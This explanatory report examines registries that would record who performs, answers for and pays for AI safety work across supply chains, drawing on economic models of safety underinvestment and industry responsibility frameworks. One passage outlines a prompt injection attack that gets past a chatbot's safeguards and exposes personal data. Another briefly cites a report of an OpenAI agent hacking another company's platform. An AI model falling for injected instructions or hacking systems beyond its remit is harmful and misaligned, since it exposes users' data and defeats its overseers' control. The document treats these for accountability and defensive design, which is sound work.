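# Registries of who performs AI safety measures and who pays for them

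## Why it is hard to see who does AI safety work

A registry of AI safety measures would record which organisation carries out each safety task on an AI product and who pays for it. Governments already keep comparable records of food factories, chemicals and medical devices. Keeping such a record is harder for AI products because they usually come from more than one company. One firm trains the model, another supplies the computers, a third writes the application and a fourth offers it to customers. These organisations form the AI supply chain, and each may do some of the safety work or assume that another is doing it.

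### One chatbot and the firms behind it

A hypothetical bank gives its customers a chatbot for questions about accounts, cards and loans. The bank rents access to the language model from a model provider, the organisation that trained it, and the model runs on machines owned by a third firm, a cloud provider. The bank's own engineers wrote the standing instructions to the model, the connection to account records and the chat window. The bank is therefore both the application developer, which builds the product, and the deployer, which puts it to use. If another bank bought the finished application from a software company, four firms would be involved in producing each reply.

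Real chains are longer and sometimes loop back on themselves. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped them in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, starting from 36 model providers and using a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and company announcements. The map covers about 9,700 actors, including chip makers, data-labelling firms, investors and regulators. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the researchers checked 50 sampled relationships by hand, 45 were correct on every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status. The map is therefore fairly accurate for what it covers, but because it relies on public documents, it misses private deals such as a contract that settles who filters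 a bank's chatbot.

Writers also disagree about what to call each party in the AI value chain. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, calls the bank a "deployer" and a firm that builds someone else's model into an application an "integrator". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls that firm the "deployer" and the bank a "user". *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) splits the chain into six roles, from infrastructure down to consumers. Two firms filling in the same form could easily mean different things by the same word.

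### Why nobody sees the whole chain

According to BSA, developers know how they built a model but generally not how other companies use it, integrators know what they changed, and deployers know how they use the model but not how it was trained. Suppose the model provider in the bank example has found that its model starts to invent figures in long conversations. The bank would want to know that, but the provider may not know that the bank's customers hold long conversations about mortgage payments.

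Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm such as the bank may never learn of a risk that came from further up the supply chain. The supplier may keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once the product is in use.

More disclosure would help with the first of these but much less with the last, because no firm is withholding information. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with an invented workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and an open model writes a reply to match that classification.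 A passing complaint becomes a formal report, although every component did roughly what its maker intended.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. One commercial example is Breeze, a tool from the business software company HubSpot that runs on OpenAI's models and lets customers set up their own agents. Customers are responsible for guardrails specific to their agents, but they cannot inspect the underlying model. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents. Breeze has a protective layer, and an outside firm has tried to break into the tool, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results of that test.

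Each regulator also sees only part of an AI supply chain. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a British hospital tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and contains a second company's voice recognition model. The medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection and equality regulators can ask for the models' documentation, and the care inspectorate inspects the hospital.

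Some of these sources have a stake in the matter. Software companies benefit if the law holds each of them responsible only for its own part of the chain, as BSA wants, and Reed and colleagues disclose that Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, paid for their research. But the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) agrees with them on the basic point. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) calls for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. BSA and Reed and colleagues disagree mainly about the responsibility of the firm at the end of the chain. BSA would fit each company's duties to its role. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm, here the bank, primarily responsible, and have regulation recognise the others' share according to what they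 contributed, knew and could have prevented.

### Work left undone, work done twice

When firms cannot see each other's safety work, they guess at it. Fast Company Middle East published an argument that if a safety rule binds only the company nearest the customer, the model developer may do less itself because it knows the downstream firm must meet the standard. The product may then end up no safer, even though the downstream firm does more. A downstream firm may also rely too much on the developer. For example, a bank might skip its own tests because it assumes the model provider's tests covered banking, when they covered weapons and hacking.

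Duplication gets less attention. Neumann and Singh note that the model's developer, the deployer and the end user can each add restrictions to the same system, and that these layers may reinforce one another, conflict or change one another's effect. In the bank's case, the model provider might train the model to be wary of talk about fraud, the cloud provider might screen for the same thing and the bank might add its own filter. A customer who pastes in a scam message to ask whether it is genuine could then be refused because of any of these three safeguards, each of which somebody has paid for. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about incentives and interactions. Counting how often either problem occurs would require the kind of record a registry is meant to supply.

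### Performer, accountable party, payer and outcome

Being responsible for a safety measure can mean running it, being accountable for it, or paying for it. If a bank's chatbot is hosted by a cloud provider, the provider may run the filter on the chatbot's replies, while the bank answers to its regulator if the filter fails. The bank also pays for the filter through its hosting fee, unless the provider includes it for free and covers the cost itself.

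A safety function is a defined task that reduces or detects harm, such as filtering, testing a model, monitoring misuse or handling incidents. The performer is the organisation that carries out the function. The accountable party must answer for the function whether or not it does the work, and the payer is the organisation whose money finally covers the cost. The outcome is what came of the function, such as whether a test found a fault and anyone fixed it, or whether a filter stopped harmful replies or mostly annoyed people. The invented entries below show how these four details can vary independently for one chatbot.

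| Safety function | Performer | Accountable party | Payer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model before release | An outside evaluator | Model provider | Model provider | One fault found, fix confirmed |
| Filtering replies | Cloud provider | Bank | Bank, through its hosting fee | Harmful replies blocked, some honest questions refused |
| Monitoring for misuse | Model provider | Unclear from the contract | Model provider | Unknown to the bank |
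| Handling customer complaints | Bank | Bank | Bank | Refunds and corrected answers |

Existing tools tend not to record separately who does safety work, who answers for it and who pays for it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, recommends a responsibility matrix that names who "owns" each job, from model design and validation to incident response and redress for users. An owner in that sense might do the work, answer for it, or both, and the matrix does not show who pays. Shared responsibility frameworks, the tables that assign safety or security tasks among the firms in a chain, also record how work is divided.

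The separation matters because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. If nobody performs a function, somebody needs to start. If somebody performs it but nobody is accountable, the work can lapse without consequence. An accountable party may also lack knowledge or control. Reed and colleagues cite the view of two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. Finally, a payer who gains nothing from the work has a reason to buy less of it.

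### What counts as a registry

People use "registry", "index" and "database" loosely, but the main difference is who supplies the facts. In a registry, the listed organisations or an authority submit entries under fixed rules. Company registration is a familiar example. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone suing it knows where to send them.

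Outsiders compile an index, mainly from public information. The agent index is one example, and the supply chain map of Cen and colleagues is in substance another. For the agent index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each of 30 agents, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. An index can show that nothing is public about a product's safety tests, but its compilers cannot make the company answer questions about them.

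An incident database records harms and near misses. The AI Incident Database is the best-known example. The event behind a July 2026 headline that Reed and colleagues cite, about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform, would suit such a database. Entries show that something went wrong, but not necessarily whose job it was to prevent it. Companies also publish safety frameworks about themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but these mostly describe what the companies intend to do.

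### From algorithms to models

Public registers of algorithms are older than ChatGPT. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant one to a 2019 order by the mayor of New York City, which covered tools that city agencies used in making decisions. China launched a national algorithm registry in 2021.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) extended the idea to large general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it in July 2023. It proposed that governments register models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable system. Developers would disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, in confidence and to the government only. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would become unlawful,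 so customers would do much of the enforcement by asking for proof of registration. The registry was meant to show governments who was building what, and the proposal did not call for safety standards at that stage.

A 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis found that China, the European Union and the United States had each adopted some form of model registry, but for different purposes. China asked for basic facts and a self-assessment from providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion. The reviewers thought the EU's database of high-risk systems resembled a contact directory more than anything else. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the United States asked for the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

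In September 2024, McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, developed the Carnegie idea into a full design. Developers would have to register a model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year, or face fines set as a share of turnover. Two of the proposed fields directly concern safety work, one for the developer's own evaluations and one for a summary of its monitoring after release.

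### Recording the task instead of the model

In all of these schemes, each entry describes a model, a system or an algorithm, and its developer usually files it. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York State's new register lists large developers but not the safety functions they perform. If a hundred banks build chatbots on one registered model and ten of them run no filter, the model's entry does not distinguish those ten from the rest.

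If each entry describes a safety function in a particular product, those ten banks are easy to find because their performer field for filtering is empty. Duplicated work is also visible, because two firms claim the same task. But the filers then include cloud providers, software companies, evaluators and banks as well as a handful of developers, and many of them have never thought of themselves as AI companies. Entries also become outdated faster, since a bank can change its cloud provider or switch off a filter while the model stays the same. McKernon and colleagues argued for a minimal registry that mostly reports information developers already have. A function-level registry would depart far from that principle if it covered every chatbot in the economy, so it would need a narrow scope.

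A deeper objection to function-level entries is that they list each safety task separately, although the tasks' effects are hard to separate. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison of AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can reliably pick out the ingredient that spoiled the taste. A function-level entry can still record the performer and the payer well enough, since a filter has an operator and a bill whatever else happens in the system. It is much less suited to recording the outcome, because when a harmful reply never reaches the customer, the reason may be the filter, the model's training or the bank's instructions.

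A search of research preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no registry that records who performed a safety measure, who paid for it and what the outcome was. The search used one query in each place and did not cover news, so it could have missed a new or obscure registry. It did find some related proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal register of which participant holds each layer of an AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a store of verified safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. The closest match is the in-house registry in *AI Trust OS* (2026), a design for managing AI inside a company. Its entries name an accountable owner for each system, link to the controls on it and keep a permanent record of every red-team exercise, but they have no field for who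 paid.

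## Deciding what the registry should reveal about safety investment

A registry's designers need to decide what they want to learn before they choose its questions. They might want to learn whether firms in an AI supply chain do less safety work when they expect another firm to do it. Economists call it crowding out when more work by one firm leads another to do less, and free-riding when a firm relies on others' work instead of doing its share.

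Two recent economic models of these reactions differ on the effect of weak safety rules. In one, a rule that covers only the firm nearest the customer can make the product less safe, while in the other a similar rule has no effect. Neither paper proposes a registry, but this difference suggests a reason to have one. The models predict different amounts of safety work by each firm, so testing them would take figures from both firms.

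### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a model provider, which they call the generalist (G), and an application developer, which they call the domain specialist (D). In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. The provider moves first and brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to a final level β₁, or leaves it alone. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the firms share that revenue. Their payoffs are:

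U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds. Its cost grows with the square of that amount, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

Suppose r is 2, both cost terms are 1, and the firms split the revenue equally, so δ is one half. (In the paper, the firms bargain over δ before either invests, but a fixed δ keeps the arithmetic short.) The provider's payoff is then β₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

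The specialist moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Each extra unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue. Once it has added x, the next small addition costs 2x per unit, so it stops when 2x equals 1, at x = 0.5. It adds this amount whatever the provider did. The provider can count on that 0.5 and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm spends 0.5², or 0.25, and keeps 0.75.

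Now a regulator sets a safety floor of 0.8 on the specialist's finished product and requires nothing of the provider. The product is already at 1.0, but the floor gives the provider a reason to contribute nothing. The specialist would then prefer to stop at 0.5, but the law requires it to reach 0.8. The provider earns 0.8 and spends nothing, which beats the 0.75 it had before. The specialist spends 0.8², or 0.64, and keeps 0.16. This is much worse for the specialist than before but still better than leaving the market, so it stays, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

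Meanwhile, total spending on safety rises from 0.50 to 0.64, because one firm now does all the work and its last additions are the most expensive. A registry that recorded only the total would show investment rising even though the product had become less safe.

A floor of 0.7 doesn't change what either firm does, so the product's safety stays at 1.0. The provider would earn 0.7 if it contributed nothing, which is less than the 0.75 it already earns. In this example, floors between 0.75 and 1.0 lower safety. If the provider kept only a fifth of the revenue, that range would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.0. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms some of the revenue, there is a range of floors just below the unregulated level that lowers safety.

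A stricter floor raises safety, but the provider still contributes little. When the floor is 1.2 and applies only to the specialist, the provider contributes about 0.1, just enough to keep the specialist in the market, and the specialist makes no profit.

Both firms do better if the regulator also covers the provider. Suppose the provider must reach 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2. Each firm adds 0.6, spends 0.36 and keeps 0.84, which is more than either earned without regulation. They could not easily have agreed on this privately, because once the provider had delivered 0.6, the specialist could add 0.5 instead of the promised 0.6 and keep 0.85. The provider would foresee this and go back to 0.5 as well. The two floors work as a commitment device, holding each firm to a promise it would otherwise break. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some firms ask for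 regulation.

The fixed revenue share makes the damage from a weak floor look larger than it may be. In the paper's worked example, r is 1, the unregulated safety level is 0.5 and the floor is 0.49. The firms agree on the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. Under the floor, the provider's share rises from 50% to about 88%, while its contribution to safety falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. Total safety falls by just 0.01, but the specialist loses all its profit. A registry that recorded the two firms' safety work but not their contract terms would show the small drop in safety but not the much larger shift in revenue.

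The paper also simulates firms that invest in performance as well as safety. In an example with one provider and three specialists, a safety floor that covered only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three products. In some simulations with such a floor, the provider put all its money into performance and left safety to the specialist. The provider's safety budget could therefore shrink while its total development budget held steady or grew.

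### How downstream firms can make up the difference

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer relations. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking, and the agency would lose reputation or face penalties. Safety training makes such accidents rarer.

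The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. The firms then bargain with it over the fees they pay for access to the model. Next, each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use. Last, the firms compete by deciding how much to produce. Each firm's choice of extra training follows this formula:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The firm adds k* data points of its own, and the provider adds n. The provider's general data are less useful for a travel agency's chatbot than the agency's own, so an exponent ρ between 0 and 1 discounts them, making their value to the firm n^ρ. The target k_m is the total at which one more data point would cost the firm as much as it saved by reducing accidents.

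Suppose k_m is 100. If the provider contributes 60, the firm adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the firm cuts its own to 20, so the total stays at 100. The product becomes safer only if the provider contributes more than 100, and by then the firm adds nothing.

Fees may not repay the provider for doing more, even when it can do the work more cheaply than the firms. In an example with invented numbers for Tsoy's formulas, 16 firms each pay 1 per data point, while the provider pays 0.1. With ρ at one half, the provider needs 3,600 data points for a contribution worth 60 to each firm, and 6,400 for one worth 80. Going from 60 to 80 costs the provider an extra 280 but saves each firm 20, or 320 in total, so the industry as a whole would gain 40.

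The provider receives only part of that saving through its fees. If its bargaining power is three quarters and it charges a flat subscription, it would recover 240 of the 280 and lose 40, so it stays at 60. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for the extra work, but each bargains separately, after the provider has invested.

In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the product less safe, because the firms make up the shortfall. Underinvestment lowers safety once the firms have stopped doing any safety work themselves. That can happen when the provider has many customers, since its work then benefits all of them and each firm may leave all the safety work to the provider.

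Competition between the firms generally increases their spending on safety. Tsoy finds that firms invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But more competition does not always increase safety, because it also lowers the profits that make investment worthwhile.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of the firms that deploy AI. A firm that checks an AI system's work pays the full cost, but others can use the precedents, tools and safety knowledge this produces. In the paper's model, deployers check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm from a failure, and they stop checking altogether if they bear almost none of it.

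The two papers make different assumptions about who benefits from a firm's work. In Tsoy's model, a firm's extra training helps only that firm. This assumption fits a bank that trains its chatbot on private customer messages fairly well, but not a bank that publishes a list of scam messages that fool chatbots, because every other bank can use the list for free. A registry could record whether a firm shares the results of its safety work, which would help show what kind of free-riding to expect.

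### Fines, subsidies and liability

In the example with a target of 100, the provider contributes 60 and each downstream firm adds 40. Requiring the firms to reach a combined total of at least 80 has no effect because they already reach 100. If the floor is 120, the provider stays at 60 and each firm raises its contribution to 60. Requiring the provider to reach 80 shifts work from the firms to the provider but leaves the total at 100. A rule for the provider would raise the total only if it required more than 100.

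Higher fines for accidents raise the firms' safety target, so they do more safety work. A subsidy for that work has the same effect on the firms, but it also weakens the provider's incentive to contribute, because the provider earns its fee partly by saving the firms money on safety and the subsidy reduces that saving. Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, and that the government pays 36% of the firms' data costs. The total amount of safety data then rises from 100 to 125, but the provider's contribution falls from 60 to about 38.

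If the government paid a quarter of the provider's data costs, the provider would raise its contribution to safety from 60 to 80 and the firms would cut theirs from 40 to 20. Total safety would stay at 100, but the combined cost of reaching it, including the government's share, would fall from 1,000 to 960. Tsoy suggests that higher taxes on the participants could fund part of the subsidy. Fines and minimum standards need no subsidy, but they reduce profits, and very strict ones could lead the firms to refuse the technology or the provider to leave the market.

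The effect of legal liability is less clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law and warns that a party with no exposure to liability will underinvest, even if it could have reduced the harm. Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the access fees, which the provider raises to cover its share, and not the amount of safety work.

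Tsoy's result depends on a favourable assumption. In that version of the model, each firm and the provider bargain over the firm's safety work and the fee together. A bank and its provider could do this if their contract specified who tests what and both could check that the work was done. If the contract barely covers safety, as in the invented chatbot entry where nobody knew who was responsible for misuse monitoring, the provider cannot easily price in the risk. Who is legally liable would then matter more.

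### Why the models disagree about weak rules

Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier paper assumes stylised quadratic costs and doesn't directly model downstream competition and bargaining. The examples suggest two more specific reasons.

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds 0.5 regardless of what it receives from the provider, so without regulation, a provider that cuts its own contribution ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor on the specialist protects the provider from part of that loss, because the specialist must now fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the firms already fill the gap without being required to, so a floor below their target gives the provider no new opportunity.

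The models also differ in who pays for the safety work the provider leaves undone. When the floor of 0.8 raises the specialist's costs from 0.25 to 0.64, the provider still collects half the revenue and bears none of the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain over fees after seeing how much safety work the provider has done. If the provider has left them more to do, its AI model is worth less to them, so they pay less.

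Each account could fit different customers of the same provider. A large bank with its own risk team may test a chatbot until it meets an internal standard and may be able to negotiate its fees, which is close to Tsoy's model. A small software company that writes the same few instructions, adds the same filter whichever model it uses, and accepts the price it is offered is more like the specialist that always adds 0.5. Neither paper tests its model against data from real firms, so it is hard to say which kind of customer is more common.

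In both models, a downstream firm can add safety or do nothing, but it can't make a product less safe. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a provider might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a firm that modifies the model could override that training. A legitimate improvement can also accidentally make the model more useful for causing harm.

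Williams and colleagues expect that rules for providers will need to cover these modifications, for example by requiring safeguards and limiting what customers can change. They warn that providers might restrict customers too much in response. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, and they want policymakers to monitor the sector in the meantime. A registry could help with that monitoring if it recorded the safeguards a firm had removed or weakened as well as those it had added.

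The models also assume that firms obey the rules. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits and fines large enough to make evasion pointless. The paper excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data increase. It also assumes that the competing firms are alike and that access to AI does not let one drive the others out of business. Its results are therefore a poor guide to whether a bank's tests could replace a provider's safety work on weapons or hacking.

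One firm's safety work can replace another's only if both address the same problem. If the provider tests whether the model helps with weapons and the bank tests whether it gives bad mortgage advice, neither has much reason to cut back when the other does more. This is a good reason to record each safety function separately, since a single figure for "safety investment" would combine overlapping and non-overlapping work.

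### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The models make different predictions about four changes that a registry might record. The predictions below from Laufer and colleagues' model assume the firms do not renegotiate their revenue split.

| Change | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| The provider does more, with no new rule | The specialist adds the same amount and safety rises | Firms cut back, and safety rises only once the provider exceeds their target |
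| A floor on downstream firms just below current safety | The provider cuts back, the specialist does more and safety falls to the floor | Nothing changes |
| A floor on downstream firms just above current safety | Safety rises to the floor, but the provider cuts back | Safety rises to the floor and the provider does at least as much as before |
| A floor on the provider just above its current contribution | The specialist adds the same amount and safety rises | Firms cut back, and safety rises only once the provider exceeds their target |

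The first change is probably the easiest to study because it needs no new law. When a provider improves its safety work on one function, such as resistance to scams, researchers could compare how much testing its customers did before and after. If customers tested as much as before, that would favour the model of Laufer and colleagues. If they cut back by about the value of the provider's improvement, that would favour Tsoy's. But a new model often differs from the old one in many other ways. A customer might test less because the new model made fewer mistakes in general, or test more because it could do more.

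A weak floor is the most direct test, but its results are easy to misread. If nothing changed after a floor came into force, that would fit Tsoy's model, but it would also fit the other model if the floor was too low, as with the floor of 0.7. Researchers would therefore need to know how safe products were before the floor and how close the floor was to that level. It would be more informative if safety fell and the provider cut its work, because Tsoy's model does not predict that.

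European law offers a possible test with a known date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for many stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment did not defer the duties that already apply to general-purpose models. Providers of those models therefore have some duties now, while a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications will get new ones in December 2027.

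Researchers could compare how safety work on credit systems changes after that date with how it changes on AI products that the new duties do not cover, such as a chatbot that only answers questions about bank cards. If providers did less credit-related safety work once banks had to do more, that would be evidence of free-riding.

The comparison would still be imperfect. Banks may start preparing well before the deadline, so some of the effect could appear early. The existing duties on providers also matter. In the worked example, a floor of 0.5 on the provider would stop it from cutting its contribution to zero, and safety would stay at 1.0 even with the weak floor on the specialist. But the EU's duties on general-purpose models may do little to stop a provider from cutting its work on credit decisions. Those duties include documentation and, for models that pose systemic risk, evaluations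 and cybersecurity.

### What a registry could supply

Testing either model would require registry entries from both firms about the same product and safety function, on at least two dates. Entries from only one firm could mislead. If a regulator saw only that a bank had cut its testing from 40 to 20, it might conclude that the bank had become careless. If it also saw the provider's entry, it would know that the provider had raised its testing from 60 to 80 and that the total had not changed. After a weak rule, a registry that covered only banks would show them working harder but would not show that the provider had cut back.

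The registry would also need a measure of the finished product's safety that does not depend on spending, because spending can rise while safety falls, as in the first model's example, or fall from 1,000 to 960 while safety stays the same, as in the second's. A third-party evaluator could run the same test on the product before and after a change, and the registry could record both results. The test would have to cover the function in question, since a better score on hacking would be weak evidence of the quality of loan decisions.

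Contract terms would be useful too, because a weak rule might change how firms divide revenue more than how they divide work. Firms would be reluctant to reveal their terms, but a regulator might learn enough from whether fees or revenue shares changed after the rule, without knowing the exact amounts.

Even with all these fields, the entries would not directly show a firm's target or how useful it found the provider's data, so researchers would have to estimate both from how firms behaved. Money is also an awkward measure of effort, and one firm's work can raise another's costs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that when a downstream firm supplies more data to customise a model, the provider may have to pay for more computing.

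A one-off survey could collect much of the same information for less money, and might be the better first test. But voluntary requests may get few answers, as companies' limited response to the AI agent index suggests. A registry with mandatory filing could get answers from both firms and repeat the questions after each change in the rules. A sample of credit systems and comparable products outside the new duties would be enough to start with, as long as the first entries came well before December 2027.

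## Defining the actors, the safety functions and the fields of an entry

A researcher can compare a bank's registry entry with its model provider's only if both firms use words like "testing", "filtering" and "responsible" to mean the same things. Two industry groups have published shared responsibility frameworks, and a registry could borrow much of its vocabulary from them, but two firms using either framework could still describe the same work differently.

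### Five layers and eight roles

The Coalition for Secure AI published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in May 2026 and credits Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, with contributing to it.

The framework divides an AI system into five layers. For the bank's chatbot, the business and usage layer covers the regulations the bank must follow and its own rules for using AI. The information layer covers the data the chatbot can reach, such as account records. The application layer is the chatbot, and the platform layer is the computers and services that run the model. The model provider layer covers how the provider trained the model and what data it used.

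There are also eight roles: model providers, data providers, firms that serve a model (run it and return its answers), platform providers that supply the computing, suppliers of software for building agents, application developers, users, and the people who govern AI systems. Those people are risk officers and compliance teams, who would normally work for the bank, so the list mixes companies with departments. The tables that divide up the work have only five columns, with none for data providers or for firms that only serve models.

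Those tables mark each party as responsible, accountable, supporting or not involved. "Responsible" roughly means doing the work, so the first two labels come close to performer and accountable party. For example, the cloud provider is responsible for controlling who can log in, and the organisation using the AI is accountable for it. For computing infrastructure, the table marks the cloud provider as accountable and nobody as responsible, presumably because the same firm fills both roles. A registry should require both names even when they are the same.

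The framework's main rule is: "There should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." Its main example is a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The attack gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The framework splits the accountability four ways:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for such attacks, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
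- The cloud provider answers for keeping customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

This division is sensible, and a registry could turn it into four or more entries with little rewriting. If the bank both built and deployed the chatbot, its name would appear in the last two.

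The framework is less clear about filtering. One table lists the model provider as accountable for content filtering and the deploying organisation as responsible for it. Another lists the application developer as accountable for the application's safety systems. The role descriptions assign output filtering to application developers and output monitoring to firms that serve models. The bank and its model provider could each conclude from this that the other is accountable for filtering the chatbot's replies.

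A registry could avoid the problem if it defined each function by what it examines, what it can do and when it acts. Filtering replies would then mean running software that checks a reply after the model has written it and before the customer sees it, and that can block or change it. Training the model to refuse and checking the customer's message before it reaches the model would each be a separate function.

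### A longer list with shared owners

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud computing, has a much more detailed framework. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes 243 controls, or things an organisation should do to keep an AI system secure, in 18 domains. For each control, the matrix gives its type, who owns it, which part of the technology it protects, when in the system's life it applies and which threats it addresses. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that an update raised the count to 247, with a matching questionnaire of 320 questions.

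The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles, which overlap only partly with the coalition's eight. The matches below are approximate.

| Organisation | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Model provider | Model provider |
| Supplies the computing | AI platform provider | Cloud service provider |
| Runs the model for others | AI model serving | Orchestrated service provider |
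| Supplies software for building agents | Agentic platform and framework provider | Orchestrated service provider |
| Builds the chatbot | Application developer | Application provider |
| Puts the chatbot to use | AI system governance, AI system users | AI customer |
| Supplies training data | Data provider | No separate role |
| Tests the model or product from outside | No separate role | No separate role |

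Neither framework has a role for third-party evaluators, although both call for outside testing or audits. The omission makes sense if the purpose is to tell the firms in a supply chain what to do. A registry of who performs safety work needs a role for evaluators, because they sometimes perform that work.

The two groups also disagree about sharing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells organisations, in control STA-05, to set out "the shared ownership and applicability" of every control in the matrix. The advice that follows is mostly about owners inside one company. It suggests that data scientists and engineers own the controls for developing the model, and that operations, legal and customer support teams split those for distributing it. A firm that followed this advice might write "security team" in a registry field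 that needs the name of a company.

The matrix would be too long to serve as the form itself. If the bank, the model provider and the cloud provider each reported on all 247 controls, they would have to give 741 answers for one chatbot. Many of these would have little to do with AI safety. Bregkou compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and found that 104 of the controls had no counterpart there. Of those, 97 covered general matters such as physical security, staffing and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards.

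The matrix's numbering could still be useful. Its control against prompt injection is AIS-15, and SEF-04 covers testing how well a firm responds to an AI incident. If the bank and its model provider both cite SEF-04, a reader at least knows they are describing the same kind of work. They would also need to cite the matrix's version, since the list has already changed once.

### Who monitors misuse on Amazon Bedrock

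Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through its Bedrock service. AWS's published terms are detailed enough to fill in part of an entry for misuse monitoring.

Suppose the bank built its chatbot on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. AWS would then do the monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to that model for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and people at AWS may review what its classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, so a customer who doesn't agree to it normally cannot use the model. Anthropic does not receive the conversations, and AWS bars model providers from the accounts in which it hosts their models.

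The arrangement depends on the model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag. It exempts OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, AWS keeps nothing.

The entry for misuse monitoring also depends on the customer. Until the end of 2026, AWS exempts customers eligible for a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from having their Fable traffic stored. Two banks could therefore run the same model on the same cloud and have different entries.

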